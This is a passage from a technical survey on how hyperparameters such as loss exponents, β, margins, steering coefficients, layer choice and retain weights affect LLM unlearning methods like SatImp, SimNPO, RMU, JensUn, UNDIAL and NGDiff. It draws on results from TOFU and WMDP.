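The push on the token's logit is $p^\gamma(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability. It peaks at $p = \gamma/(\gamma+1)$ and fades as $p$ falls further. It drops to a tenth of its peak at $p = 0.03$ when γ = 1, at 0.13 when γ = 2, and at 0.33 when γ = 4. Doubling the exponent therefore leaves the target tokens noticeably more likely by the time the push fades.

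Yang and colleagues found the matching pattern in experiments that varied the exponent γ from 0 to 5 on TOFU, with a retain loss, for both Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B. As γ rose, the models retained more and forgot less, so the team chose γ = 2 as a compromise. Raising γ weakened forgetting much more when they averaged the weights over whole answers or batches than when each token had its own weight.

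SatImp adds a second factor:

$$w = p^{\gamma_1}(1-p)^{\gamma_2}$$

The first factor reduces the weight of tokens the model has already forgotten. The second reduces the weight of tokens to which the model assigns very high probability. Yang and colleagues added the second factor after they hand-labelled the tokens that carry the meaning in TOFU's answers and found that these tend to have lower probabilities than the rest. Increasing $\gamma_1$ shifts the weight towards likely tokens, while increasing $\gamma_2$ shifts it towards unlikely ones.

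These exponents also change the balance with the retain loss. With SatImp's values, $\gamma_1 = 5$ and $\gamma_2 = 1$, the push on a logit never exceeds 0.015, compared with 0.15 for WGA at γ = 2 and nearly 1 for plain ascent. At the same λ, the retain loss therefore has about ten times as much influence relative to the strongest forget push in SatImp as it does in WGA. Anyone who changes an exponent needs to tune λ again.

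This could explain why at least 84% of the Challenger facts remained after SatImp at every λ in the table above. If those runs used the same exponents, the retain loss at λ = 10 had several hundred times the relative influence it had in GradDiff at λ = 1. A sweep with λ well below 5 would test this explanation.

None of these constants replaces the retain loss. Yang and colleagues ran five forget losses on Llama-2-7B with and without a retain loss, and scored the models without mixing. Each cell gives Extraction Strength first on retained data, then on the forget set. The original model scored about 0.85 on both.

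| Forget loss | 1% set, no retain loss | 1% set, with retain loss | 5% set, no retain loss | 5% set, with retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.40, 0.06 | 0.48, 0.09 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.21, 0.00 |
| NPO | 0.54, 0.09 | 0.67, 0.11 | 0.11, 0.06 | 0.58, 0.11 |
| SimNPO | 0.48, 0.09 | 0.78, 0.29 | 0.09, 0.05 | 0.68, 0.20 |
| WGA | 0.48, 0.02 | 0.76, 0.05 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.66, 0.00 |
| SatImp | 0.65, 0.06 | 0.80, 0.06 | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.69, 0.00 |

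On the 1% set, SatImp's weights protect the model fairly well on their own. On the 5% set, which takes five times as many updates, the model collapses as completely under WGA and SatImp as under plain ascent, even though WGA's loss has a floor. Weights that favour likely tokens may be part of the problem, because these tokens include common words and grammatical endings, and lowering their probability damages every sentence the model writes.

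### β and the margin in SimNPO

SimNPO's weight depends on the average log-probability per token, so we can calculate how its two constants affect the weight. The table gives the geometric mean token probability at which the weight falls to 0.1.

| β | No margin | Margin δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.09 | 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.04 |
| 2.5 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Halving β squares this probability, as in the top right-hand cell, and doubling β takes its square root. At β = 5 without a margin, the weight is almost zero when the average token still has a probability of 0.55, so SimNPO can stall too early, just as NPO can on a long answer. At β = 2.5, the weight doesn't get that small until the probability falls to 0.31. A margin of 1 partly offsets a β that is too high, so the two constants need to be tuned together.

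Few experiments measure the effect of these constants. Yang and colleagues searched β between 2 and 3 and reported the tuned result, and Peleg and colleagues varied SimNPO's learning rate and λ but not its β or margin. The calculation suggests that doubling or halving β matters, but it leaves out the retain loss and the limited length of a real run.

### What a factor of two costs

The λ and β sweeps by Wang and colleagues allow a rough ranking. The table shows how much the forget score changes, in either direction, between tested values that differ by a factor of two. It includes every such pair across the three forget sets on Llama-2-7B, excluding failed runs.

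| Constant | Average change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|
| λ in GradDiff | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| λ in the KL variant | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| λ in NPO | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| β in NPO | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Results for the repeated NPO setting differed by 0.06 on average and 0.11 at most, so the order of the first three rows is uncertain. The largest changes in those rows are well above 0.11, but the largest changes for β are not. This supports ranking λ above β, at least after mixing and with β tested only at λ = 1.

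The exponents in WGA and SatImp do not fit into this ranking because Yang and colleagues scored their models without mixing. They describe SatImp as sensitive to its parameters and published the sweep of its two exponents in their code repository instead of the paper. The calculation above is the only basis for judging SimNPO's β and margin. The practical advice is clearer for NPO with a KL retain loss, where it makes sense to vary λ in the first runs and include values far above 1.

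## Layer choice and steering strength in representation methods

The right values of RMU's layer ℓ, steering coefficient c and retain weight λ depend on one another, so sweeping only one can easily give misleading results.

### What RMU does to the model

RMU trains layer ℓ and the two before it to push forget-set activations towards a fixed random vector $cu$ and hold retain-set activations in place. If training succeeds, the layers above ℓ, which keep their original weights, receive nearly the same vector for any forget-set text, so they have little information for producing an answer. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on the chat model Zephyr-7B in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, recording the highest logit at each of 30 generated tokens for WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions. After RMU, these logits were lower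 and less spread out, so the model had become less confident in its answers.

The entries of the random direction $u$ are drawn between 0 and 1, so they are all positive, and two independently drawn directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. The choice of seed for $u$ is therefore probably a minor source of variation.

### Why c has no meaning on its own

Each layer of the model adds its output to the activation it received, so activations tend to grow longer with depth. Llama-style models rescale the activation to a standard length before each layer uses it, so later layers respond mostly to its direction. RMU therefore has to change the activation's direction, and the size of that change depends on how large the steering coefficient c is relative to the activation's normal length.

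Suppose the original activation $h_0$ is at right angles to $u$, and training has moved it a fraction $t$ of the way along the straight line to $cu$. It has then turned by an angle $\varphi$ with

$$\tan\varphi = \frac{t}{1-t}\cdot\frac{c}{\lVert h_0\rVert}$$

The table applies this to c = 6.5, the value Dang and colleagues took from earlier work.

| Normal activation length | Turn after a tenth of the way | Turn after half the way |
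|---|---|---|
| 65 | 0.6° | 6° |
| 6.5 | 6° | 45° |
| 1.3 | 29° | 79° |
| 0.65 | 48° | 84° |

If activations at the chosen layer have length 65, training can move them halfway to the steering target and barely change the later layers' input. Training also has to cancel most of what the earlier layers have built up, using only three layers' weights. If the activations have length 0.65, moving them a tenth of the way is enough to scramble them, and the activations of any retain text that resembles the forget text are likely to move too.

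Dang and colleagues ran RMU on Zephyr-7B at every layer from 3 to 31 with c fixed at 6.5. It worked at layers 3 to 10 and did little at layers 11 to 31. In the early layers, forget-set activations started shorter than 6.5 and grew towards that length during training. In the later layers, they started longer, their length stayed the same, and the forget loss did not converge.

At layer 7, raising c lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions further, but large values also significantly reduced accuracy on MMLU.

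### The analysis behind Adaptive RMU

Dang and colleagues tried to derive the right c by treating the target vector as noise injected into the model. Let $g$ be the part of the model between layer ℓ and some later layer, and $\hat h$ the mean activation of the forget set at layer ℓ. The noise sensitivity of $g$ to a perturbation $\xi$ is the relative change in its output:

$$\Phi = \frac{\lVert g(\hat h+\xi)-g(\hat h)\rVert^2}{\lVert g(\hat h)\rVert^2}$$

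Replacing $\hat h$ with the target amounts to adding $\xi = cu+\epsilon-\hat h$, where $\epsilon$ is the small error left after training. If one approximates $g$ by its Jacobian $J$, the matrix of its derivatives, then Φ becomes a quadratic in c. Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$c = \frac{\lVert J(\hat h-\epsilon)\rVert}{\lVert Ju\rVert}\,\cos\big(Ju,\;J(\hat h-\epsilon)\big)$$

When $\epsilon$ is small, doubling the length of $\hat h$ doubles this c. The formula also links a larger c to closer alignment between $u$ and the forget activations. Dang and colleagues found that the cosine between the two approached 1 at layer 7 as c rose.

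The derivation is a weak guide to choosing c, though, because the c that minimises Φ changes the later layers' output least, and RMU is supposed to disrupt that output. Dang and colleagues say that their argument does not directly determine which c suits which layer.

Their measurement is more useful. They added the same fixed perturbation to the mean activation in Zephyr-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and found that noise sensitivity fell with depth. One would expect this if activations grow longer, since a fixed perturbation is then a smaller share of the whole. Later layers therefore need a larger c. (The paper prints "larger c" for the early layers as well, apparently by mistake.)

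Adaptive RMU builds this into the loss by setting c separately for each forget example $x$:

$$c(x) = \kappa\,\lVert h_0(x)\rVert$$

The paper writes the factor κ as β, which is unrelated to the β in NPO. The program can compute the lengths once and store them, so the method takes no more compute than RMU. Dang and colleagues still had to choose κ by hand, searching 2, 3, 5 and 10 and reporting results for 5. They claim that the search for c no longer has to start again at every layer.

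At layer 7 of Zephyr-7B, with guessing at 25%, the scores were:

| Model | Biology accuracy (%) | Cybersecurity accuracy (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7 | 43.5 | 58.1 |
| RMU, c = 6.5 | 28.8 | 28.8 | 56.8 |
| Adaptive RMU, κ = 5 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 55.0 |

Adaptive RMU forgot a little more here and lost a little more general knowledge. The difference in forgetting was larger at deeper layers. Averaged over layers 11 to 31, its accuracy was 15.6 points lower than RMU's on biology and 9.6 points lower on cybersecurity. But this comparison favours Adaptive RMU, because RMU kept c = 6.5 even at layers where activation norms exceed 6.5. Tuning RMU's c at each layer would have given a stronger baseline and might have closed much of the gap.

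### Scaling c does not make every layer work

Dang and colleagues also ran Adaptive RMU on three other models, again at every layer from 3 to 31. The table below shows selected layers, and each cell gives biology accuracy and then MMLU, both in per cent.

| Layer | Yi-6B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.8, 60.0 | 71.2, 62.0 | 67.3, 58.7 |
| 3 | 65.0, 60.1 | 46.4, 60.7 | 28.0, 54.5 |
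| 5 | 35.2, 59.4 | 28.2, 59.7 | 27.6, 54.9 |
| 7 | 26.1, 56.5 | 29.3, 60.0 | 26.3, 55.7 |
| 8 | 63.3, 59.9 | 33.7, 60.1 | 24.5, 47.3 |
| 9 | 26.2, 56.8 | 36.0, 59.6 | 25.7, 53.0 |
| 11 | 27.4, 48.1 | 64.9, 61.3 | 27.6, 35.1 |
| 14 | 25.4, 55.6 | 59.6, 61.8 | 35.6, 51.5 |
| 17 | 30.3, 45.4 | 35.5, 61.3 | 27.4, 56.7 |
| 21 | 41.0, 59.3 | 33.7, 60.8 | 42.0, 58.1 |
| 25 | 39.2, 59.4 | 69.6, 61.9 | 57.5, 58.6 |
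| 31 | 64.8, 60.1 | 70.4, 62.1 | 66.0, 58.2 |

Suppose a layer works if accuracy is at most 35% on both biology and cybersecurity, and MMLU falls by no more than five points. Of the 29 layers tested, six work on Yi-6B (7, 9, 13, 14, 19 and 20), five on Llama-3-8B (5 to 8, and 21) and six on Mistral-7B (5, 6, 7, 12, 16 and 17). Only layer 7 works on all three, and it also works on Zephyr-7B. A few more layers miss by a point or less, so the counts depend somewhat on the thresholds.

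On Llama-3-8B, MMLU never drops below 59.6%, so every failure is under-unlearning, and a larger κ might make unlearning work at some of those layers. On Mistral-7B, several layers between 8 and 15 give good forgetting but damage general knowledge, most severely at layer 11, and these would need a smaller κ or a larger λ. If so, κ = 5 is too low for Llama-3-8B and too high for Mistral-7B, and scaling c by the activation length reduces the need to tune it but does not remove it.

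The result at layer 8 of Yi-6B is harder to explain. Unlearning there barely changes accuracy, while unlearning at the layers on either side reduces it to chance. Random variation could be the cause, but Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues repeated some of their unlearning runs on WMDP in *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) and found a standard deviation of only about half a percentage point in accuracy. Unless runs near the edge of the working range vary far more than that, the gap at layer 8 is either a real property of the model or a mistake in that run.

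### The retain weight and the retain data

RMU usually needs a much larger λ than the other methods. Dang and colleagues used 1,200. To see why, imagine the worst case, in which training shifts forget and retain activations by the same distance $d$ towards a target $D$ away. The loss is then $(D-d)^2+\lambda d^2$, and its minimum is at

$$d = \frac{D}{1+\lambda}$$

At λ = 1, retain activations move halfway to the random target. At λ = 1,200, both retain and forget activations move less than a thousandth of the way. With a large λ, RMU can therefore unlearn only to the extent that the three trainable layers can separate forget text from retain text.

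Encyclopaedia articles are easy to tell apart from biosecurity papers, but WMDP's own retain sets contain general biology papers and ordinary code. When Dang and colleagues switched the retain data to these sets, Adaptive RMU almost stopped working. At 26 of the 29 layers of Zephyr-7B, biology accuracy stayed within two points of the original. Unlearning at layers 6 and 10 lowered biology accuracy but also reduced MMLU to 30% and 29%, and at layer 8 both scores fell a lot. The biology retain and forget sets had an average overlap of 21% for single words and 5.5% for word pairs, and the overlap was higher for cybersecurity.

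Dang and colleagues kept λ at 1,200 in this experiment, so we don't know whether a lower value would have made the model forget without collapsing. They also left their settings unchanged for another hard case, removing economics, law or physics from the model while keeping the other MMLU subjects. The retain data was encyclopaedia text. At the eight layers where accuracy fell to 30% or less on all three topics, accuracy on the remaining subjects dropped from 59% to between 30% and 45%. The retain data was easy to separate from the forget topics, but training on it did little to preserve accuracy on neighbouring subjects.

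### A grid search on Llama-3-8B

Kolbeinsson and colleagues ran the grid search that most directly suggests RMU is fragile. They needed a working RMU model of Llama-3-8B to combine with knowledge editing and compression, and searched three settings:

| Setting | Values searched | Value chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Retain weight λ | 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Layer | 3, 17 | 3 |
| Training length (batches) | 100, 150, 200, 250, 300 | 250 |

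Most hyperparameter combinations reportedly either left the model unaffected or significantly harmed its utility. The chosen combination cut average accuracy on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions from 58% to 29%, with a smaller drop on MMLU, from 62% to 57%.

The paper gives no scores for the other combinations, so the size and shape of the working range remain unknown. The number of combinations is also unclear. The grid has 50 if "3, 17" means two layers, or 375 if it means every layer from 3 to 17.

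Some of the failures probably come from the grid's design. Neighbouring values of λ differ by a factor of ten, so a working range spanning a factor of five could fall between them. More importantly, the team left c at the default in the published RMU code while changing the layer. On Zephyr-7B, a fixed c made every layer beyond the tenth look useless.

Kolbeinsson and colleagues also found no effective RMU settings for Yi 1.5 9B Chat. Adaptive RMU worked at six layers of the smaller Yi-6B, so it would be sensible to try a longer target vector before concluding that RMU does not suit the Yi family.

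The two teams also got different results at layer 3 of Llama-3-8B. Kolbeinsson's team chose it and reached an average of 29%, while Adaptive RMU, with a similar λ, left 46% on biology and 33% on cybersecurity. So a layer that fails at one target length can work at another. The reason may be that activations at layer 3 are so short that five times their length is still less than the default c.

### Depth and c on TOFU

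All these experiments used off-the-shelf models and WMDP. RMU did much worse on TOFU in tests by Wang and colleagues. The total collapse before model mixing, already seen with Llama-2-7B on the 1% forget set, also occurred on the other two forget sets and with Phi-1.5.

The formula in their paper suggests two possible reasons for the collapse. It gives the retain term no weight, so λ is 1. It also draws the entries of $u$ between 0 and 1 without rescaling the vector to length one. Llama-2-7B activations have 4,096 entries, so such a vector has a length of about 37. If the code follows the formula, c = 4 means a target of length 148, about 23 times as long as the 6.5 used on Zephyr-7B. The low λ probably does not explain the collapse alone, because RMU kept nearly all its retain accuracy on the Challenger facts at values of λ from 0.5 to 6. A small λ combined with a very long target is more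 likely to be destructive.

Wang and colleagues swept c at a shallow, a middle and a deep layer of Llama-2-7B (layers 11, 22 and 33), and scored the models after mixing. Layer 33 is the last before the output. Each cell in the table gives Extraction Strength on the forget set for the three layers, in that order.

| c | 1% forget set | 5% forget set | 10% forget set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
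| 0 | 0.60, 0.51, 0.64 | 0.73, 0.64, 0.71 | 0.82, 0.62, 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.63, 0.51, 0.46 | 0.74, 0.43, 0.65 | 0.69, 0.76, 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.67, 0.43, 0.28 | 0.64, 0.51, 0.67 | 0.68, 0.73, 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.72, 0.51, 0.30 | 0.68, 0.40, 0.60 | 0.58, 0.75, 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.63, 0.48, 0.40 | 0.68, 0.63, 0.70 | 0.63, 0.69, 0.77 |
| 7 | 0.71, 0.48, 0.33 | 0.68, 0.67, 0.70 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.62, 0.41, 0.38 | 0.64, 0.66, 0.78 | 0.55, 0.65, 0.74 |
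| Average over c | 0.65, 0.48, 0.40 | 0.68, 0.56, 0.69 | 0.64, 0.68, 0.74 |

On average, the deep layer did best on the 1% forget set, the middle layer on the 5% set and the shallow layer on the 10% set. Calibration error explains part of the deep layer's lead on the 1% set. The layer's best score, 0.28 at c = 2, came from a model whose retention score was 0.698, well below the target of 0.745. Interpolating between that model and the original gives a forget score of about 0.47 at the target retention, close to the middle layer's average. But at c = 7 the deep layer scored 0.33 with retention slightly above the target, so calibration error does not explain the whole lead.

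The effect of c is much harder to see. Doubling it changes the forget score by 0.05 on average, about as much as repeating an NPO run did. The only fairly steady trend is at the shallow layer on the 10% set, where a larger c tends to give more forgetting. Even c = 0 often gives similar results to the other values, although it makes the target the zero vector, so $u$ plays no part and training only pushes the activations toward zero.

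On Phi-1.5's 1% set, all seven values of c at the middle layer give a forget score of 0.597, the same as the original model's. The score does not vary with c because none of the calibrated models has forgotten anything.

Mixing could be hiding a real effect of c, as it could for β in NPO. Wang and colleagues report scores before mixing for only one RMU configuration per model.

Their choice of settings is also hard to reconstruct. They recommend layer 21 with c = 2 for Llama-2-7B, though their sweep tested layers 11, 22 and 33. The RMU scores in their main comparison match those for layer 22 with c = 4 to four decimal places. On the 1% set, those settings scored 0.51, while the deep layer with c = 7 would have scored 0.33.

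### The gradient study

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, a follow-up with the same lead author, looked at depth during training instead of afterwards. At each step they computed

$$e = \nabla_\theta R(\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta L_f(\theta)$$

where $R$ is the model's ordinary prediction loss on some set of examples. A negative value means that a small step to reduce the forget loss would raise the prediction loss on those examples. A good method gives strongly negative values on the forget set and values of zero or more on retained data.

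One study tested RMU on TOFU's 5% forget set, using activations from layers 11, 22 and 33 of Llama-2-7B and setting the steering strength c to 0, 1 and 5. Training was unstable at layer 33. Changing c also changed the curves a lot, especially at the shallow and deep layers, and the study warns that a bad choice can work against forgetting. It recommends the middle layers by default. At every depth, though, the effects on forget and retained data were similar in size, as they are in gradient ascent.

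This advice rests on one model and one forget set, and the middle layer also did best on that set in the sweep of c. On WMDP, Adaptive RMU worked best on Llama-3-8B at layers 5 to 8 of 32, well before the middle. In both sources of evidence, the last few layers are usually a poor choice. This is probably because a loss at the final layer has almost no later computation to disrupt, and because activations there have large norms, so the required changes are large.

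The follow-up also replaced RMU's own retain loss with the KL version. Without mixing, RMU then scored 0.26 on retained data and 0.02 on the forget set for Llama-2-7B's 10% set. The retained-data score was still far below 0.83, but it had not collapsed completely. Model Utility fell only from 0.63 to 0.59, so the same run would have looked much less damaging in a sweep scored on that measure.

Wang and colleagues also tested RMU's retain loss with NPO and found it too unstable to recommend. They added it unweighted, as they did the other retain losses. The teams that got RMU to work on WMDP gave the retain loss a weight of 1,000 or more, so the poor result may be due more to the weighting than to the loss itself.

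The 2024 sweep listed zeros for c = 0 at layer 22 on two forget sets. The follow-up gives ordinary scores for the same runs, and the table above uses those. The follow-up also replaces the four zeros in the NPO sweep of β with scores between 0.29 and 0.50, so those zeros were probably missing results rather than a sign that NPO breaks down at certain values of β.

### A narrow range or a flat one?

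The table lists the values that these teams settled on.

| Work | Model | Layer | Steering coefficient c | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dang and colleagues, RMU | Zephyr-7B | 7 | 6.5 | 1,200 |
| Dang and colleagues, Adaptive RMU | Zephyr-7B | 7 | 5 × activation length | 1,200 |
| Kolbeinsson and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 3 | code default | 1,000 |
| Wang and colleagues | Phi-1.5 | 9 | 4 (u not rescaled) | 1 |
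| Wang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 21 | 2 (u not rescaled) | 1 |

The spread is far wider in *REVS*, a paper on removing memorised sensitive information. The chosen steering coefficient ranges from about 0.16 to 1,000, a factor of more than 6,000, across two models and two datasets.

Each case may have a narrow working range in a different place. The argument for Adaptive RMU implies some variation, because c has to scale with the length of the activations. But this probably doesn't explain the whole spread. For it to do so, normal activation lengths would have to differ by a factor of about 1,250 between the cases, even if any κ from 2 to 10 worked equally well.

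The spread could also mean that c hardly matters. If every value between 0.16 and 1,000 gives nearly the same score, random variation determines which scores best, and the best values will be scattered across the range searched. The TOFU sweep looks somewhat like this for c between 0 and 10, but on Zephyr-7B, c clearly mattered at layer 7.

The trade-off between c and λ could produce the same spread if good pairs lie along a diagonal. Each λ would then have a narrow range of good values for c, although c would appear unconstrained if λ were ignored.

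The chosen values alone cannot distinguish these cases, but a few extra runs could. The test that needs the least compute is to swap the chosen values, running c = 0.16 where the search chose 1,000 and the reverse, with everything else unchanged. If c hardly matters, the scores will stay about the same. If the range of good values is narrow, the small value should leave the knowledge in place and the large one should badly damage the model. If the best c depends on λ, the scores would recover when the swap is repeated with λ retuned.

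A full answer requires plotting forgetting and utility against c for each case, with the layer, λ and learning rate fixed, several seeds per point and no model mixing. Plotting them against c divided by the normal activation length would also test the rule behind Adaptive RMU. If the rule is right, curves from different layers and models should line up. The plot has to show both forgetting and utility, because a curve can be flat when RMU has no effect at any value of c, as at Phi-1.5's middle layer.

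## Methods designed to need less tuning

Researchers have proposed several ways to reduce sensitivity to hyperparameters. JensUn and UNDIAL give the forget loss a fixed endpoint where training can stop. Bounded adapters limit the size of weight changes. NGDiff automatically sets the learning rate and the balance between the forget and retain losses, and a recent variant of RMU learns its retain weight during training. Null-space adapters confine the update to directions that barely affect the model's behavior on retained text.

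### JensUn

JensUn measures both losses with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with average $M = (P+Q)/2$,

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q) = \tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

Jensen-Shannon divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69, whereas KL divergence has no upper bound. The forget loss compares the model's prediction with the refusal "No idea", repeated to fill the length of the original answer. The retain loss compares the current model with the original one, so it starts at zero.

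Let $q$ be the probability of the refusal's next token. Singh and colleagues show that the forget gradient on the logits has a total size of $2(1-q)$ with KL divergence and $q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}$ with JensUn's loss.

| q | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 2.00 | 1.98 | 1.80 | 1.34 | 0.20 |
| JensUn | 0.0009 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

The KL gradient is largest at the first step, as in ordinary refusal training, while the JensUn gradient peaks when the refusal has a probability of about a third and then shrinks. AdamW rescales gradients, so a small gradient does not necessarily mean small steps. JensUn's benefit more likely comes from the ratio between its forget and retain gradients. The retain gradient is about as large as the forget gradient as soon as the model drifts, and Singh and colleagues found that the two stayed similar in size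 throughout training.

They varied the retain weight on LPF, their set of questions about historical events. The table shows their weights as the ratio λ. The original model answered 76% of the questions correctly and had a retain accuracy of 53%. Retain accuracy can rise above 53% because it was measured on the same questions used in training.

| Method | λ | Answers still known (%) | Retain accuracy (%) | Win rate |
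|---|---|---|---|---|
| JensUn | 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5 | 0, 1, 2, 38, 48 | 49, 49, 49, 49, 50 | 0.48, 0.50, 0.50, 0.52, 0.52 |
| GradDiff | 1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.9, 1.96 | 0, 5, 4, 8, 16, 67 | 59, 70, 71, 78, 80, 84 | 0.21, 0.23, 0.26, 0.31, 0.29, 0.18 |
| RMU | 1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.8, 2.4 | 19, 19, 18, 19, 25 | 52, 52, 52, 53, 53 | 0.38, 0.41, 0.42, 0.42, 0.44 |
| SimNPO | 4, 4.8, 6, 7.2, 8, 8.8 | 25, 25, 30, 30, 29, 33 | 74, 82, 77, 76, 70, 78 | 0.07, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.12, 0.10 |

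JensUn removes nearly all the targeted knowledge for λ between 0.5 and 2, and the model's responses remain about as good as the original model's at every value tested. Its sweep covers a factor of ten, but the sweeps for the other three methods cover only about a factor of two, which is too narrow to show how well those methods tolerate changes in their hyperparameters.

GradDiff's jump from 16% to 67% after a 3% change in λ is suspicious. It would make sense if the two loss weights had summed to one, because the ratio of the retain weight to the forget weight would then have risen from 19 to 49. But Singh and colleagues say they kept the forget weight at its default.

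They tested the learning rate less thoroughly. On LPF they tried JensUn at only two rates, 9 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, and RMU at five rates spanning a factor of ten. On RWKU they tried JensUn at 6 × 10⁻⁷, 8 × 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At these rates, the model still completed 15%, 16% and 8% of the statements about the forgotten people, and its accuracy on related statements fell from 60% to 38%, 41% and 29%.

JensUn also did well on the Challenger facts, working across at least a twofold range of learning rates, but Singh and Peleg worked on both papers, so this was not an independent test. At the lowest rate, JensUn still left 96% of the facts in the model. In a June 2026 comparison on TOFU, JensUn also removed too little at the smallest learning rates, and the researchers had to narrow their search.

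The wording of the refusal seems to matter little. With "Don't know that" as the target, the model still forgot every LPF answer, and its win rate was 0.44.

### Why a bounded loss can leave knowledge in place

JensUn's retain loss is zero for the original model $\theta_0$, so the total loss starts at $L_f(\theta_0)$. If training reaches a model $\theta$ with a total loss no higher than that, then

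$$L_f(\theta)+\lambda L_r(\theta)\le L_f(\theta_0) \quad\Rightarrow\quad L_r(\theta)\le \frac{L_f(\theta_0)}{\lambda}$$

The second step works because the forget loss cannot go below zero. The forget loss starts at no more than 0.69 per token, so the damage to the training retain set is also limited. Gradient ascent has no such limit, because its forget loss can keep falling and offset any amount of damage.

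The same inequality limits forgetting. Suppose every model that has lost the target facts has a retain loss of at least $r$. Once $\lambda r$ exceeds $L_f(\theta_0)$, the original model has a lower total loss than any of them, so even perfect optimisation would not remove the facts. With a starting loss of 0.69 and $r = 0.25$, this happens at λ = 2.8. JensUn's jump from 2% to 38% between λ = 2 and λ = 3 looks like a threshold of this kind, as does its failure on Qwen when λ rose from 1 to 2, but slow training could produce similar results.

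A low learning rate can cause the same failure for another reason. JensUn's forget gradient is tiny until the refusal becomes reasonably likely, so a short run at a low rate can end before much forgetting happens.

Bad hyperparameter settings tend to leave a JensUn model close to the original, whereas with gradient ascent they would make the model collapse. JensUn's failure is better for users but harder to notice, because a model that has unlearned too little passes every utility test instead of writing obvious gibberish.

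### UNDIAL

Dong and colleagues presented UNDIAL in 2025 as a robust method. Its gradient on each logit is the current probability minus the target probability, so it never exceeds 1 in magnitude and falls to zero when the two match.

UNDIAL subtracts β from the target token's logit, and it should tolerate a β that is too high but not one that is too low. If a token starts at a probability of 0.99, perfect training would reduce it to 0.0045 at β = 10 and to practically zero at β = 30. At β = 3, perfect training would reduce it only to 0.83, so the model would still give the memorised answer.

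Even with a high β, UNDIAL may not remove the fact. It redistributes the probability it takes from a token to the other tokens in proportion to their original probabilities, and the most likely of these often begin another wording of the same answer. Li and colleagues described a similar shift under NPO.

UNDIAL sets an endpoint for the forget answers, but the training steps towards it can still damage other knowledge stored in the same weights. This could be one reason why UNDIAL damaged the model before removing any of the Challenger facts.

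### Bounded weight updates

Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Forgetting*, keep gradient ascent with a retain loss but limit the weights. They prove that the ascent loss can grow without limit only if the logits do too, which requires runaway weights or gradients in the final layer. When they ran GradDiff with ordinary LoRA on Phi-1.5 and TOFU's 10% forget set, the gradient norm reached about 10⁵ within 1,000 steps.

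Their remedy passes every entry of the LoRA update through a sine:

$$W = W_0 + \sin(\omega BA)$$

The method bounds the update only in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, because those layers showed most of the growth. No entry of the update can exceed 1 in absolute value, and the gradient norm stayed between 10 and 100.

A limit of 1 is loose, since most weights in these models are well below 0.1. The constant $\omega$ probably matters more. For a small entry $x$ of $BA$, $\sin(\omega x)$ is close to $\omega x$, so at $\omega = 1$ the method is nearly ordinary LoRA. AdamW moves $B$ and $A$ by about the learning rate regardless of $\omega$, so early in training the change to $W$ grows in proportion to $\omega$. At $\omega = 100$, the sine peaks when an entry of $BA$ reaches only 0.016.

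Garg and colleagues varied $\omega$ from 1 to 300 on the same model and forget set, with the learning rate fixed at 5 × 10⁻⁵. Forget Quality rose steadily until $\omega$ reached about 100, then levelled off, while Model Utility stayed stable. They conclude that $\omega$ needs only coarse tuning. That holds between 100 and 300, but the model forgets less at values below 100. Since $\omega$ also scales the early weight changes, varying it was partly like varying the learning rate, and the best $\omega$ may well change with the learning rate.

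The LoRA rank mattered less. On a Llama model with 70 billion weights, ranks of 4, 8, 16 and 32 gave Forget Quality scores of 0.42, 0.45, 0.48 and 0.46, with Model Utility at 0.69 or 0.70. The paper's text gives 0.85 to 0.92 for the same model and forget set, so one set of numbers must be wrong.

The headline result on Phi-1.5 needs similar caution. The main table gives a Forget Quality of 0.943, but five runs with what appear to be the same settings averaged 0.722, with a standard deviation of 0.021. Both values are well above the usual threshold of 0.05, as is the 0.786 scored by ME+GD, a rival method without bounded adapters that trains the model towards maximum uncertainty on the forget set. Garg and colleagues took most rival scores from other papers and did not test those methods over an equally wide range of settings, so their results don't show that bounded adapters work over a wider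 range than a well-tuned alternative.

### Normalised gradients and an automatic learning rate

Jin, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning as multi-task optimization*, remove the retain weight and the learning rate from the list of things to choose. Their method, NGDiff, scales the two gradients to length one before combining them:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, g, \qquad g = \frac{g_r}{\lVert g_r\rVert}-\frac{g_f}{\lVert g_f\rVert}$$

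Here both gradients come from the ordinary training loss, so subtracting $g_f$ performs gradient ascent on the forget set. The update is GradDiff with λ reset to $\lVert g_f\rVert/\lVert g_r\rVert$ at every step. If the forget gradient has length 5 and the retain gradient has length 0.1, λ is 50.

With $\varphi$ as the angle between the two gradients,

$$g_r\cdot g = \lVert g_r\rVert\,(1-\cos\varphi)\ \ge\ 0$$

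so a small enough step cannot raise the retain loss, and a matching calculation shows that it cannot lower the loss on the forget set. This guarantee applies to plain gradient steps. Jin and colleagues trained with Adam, which rescales each weight's step separately, so the guarantee no longer strictly holds.

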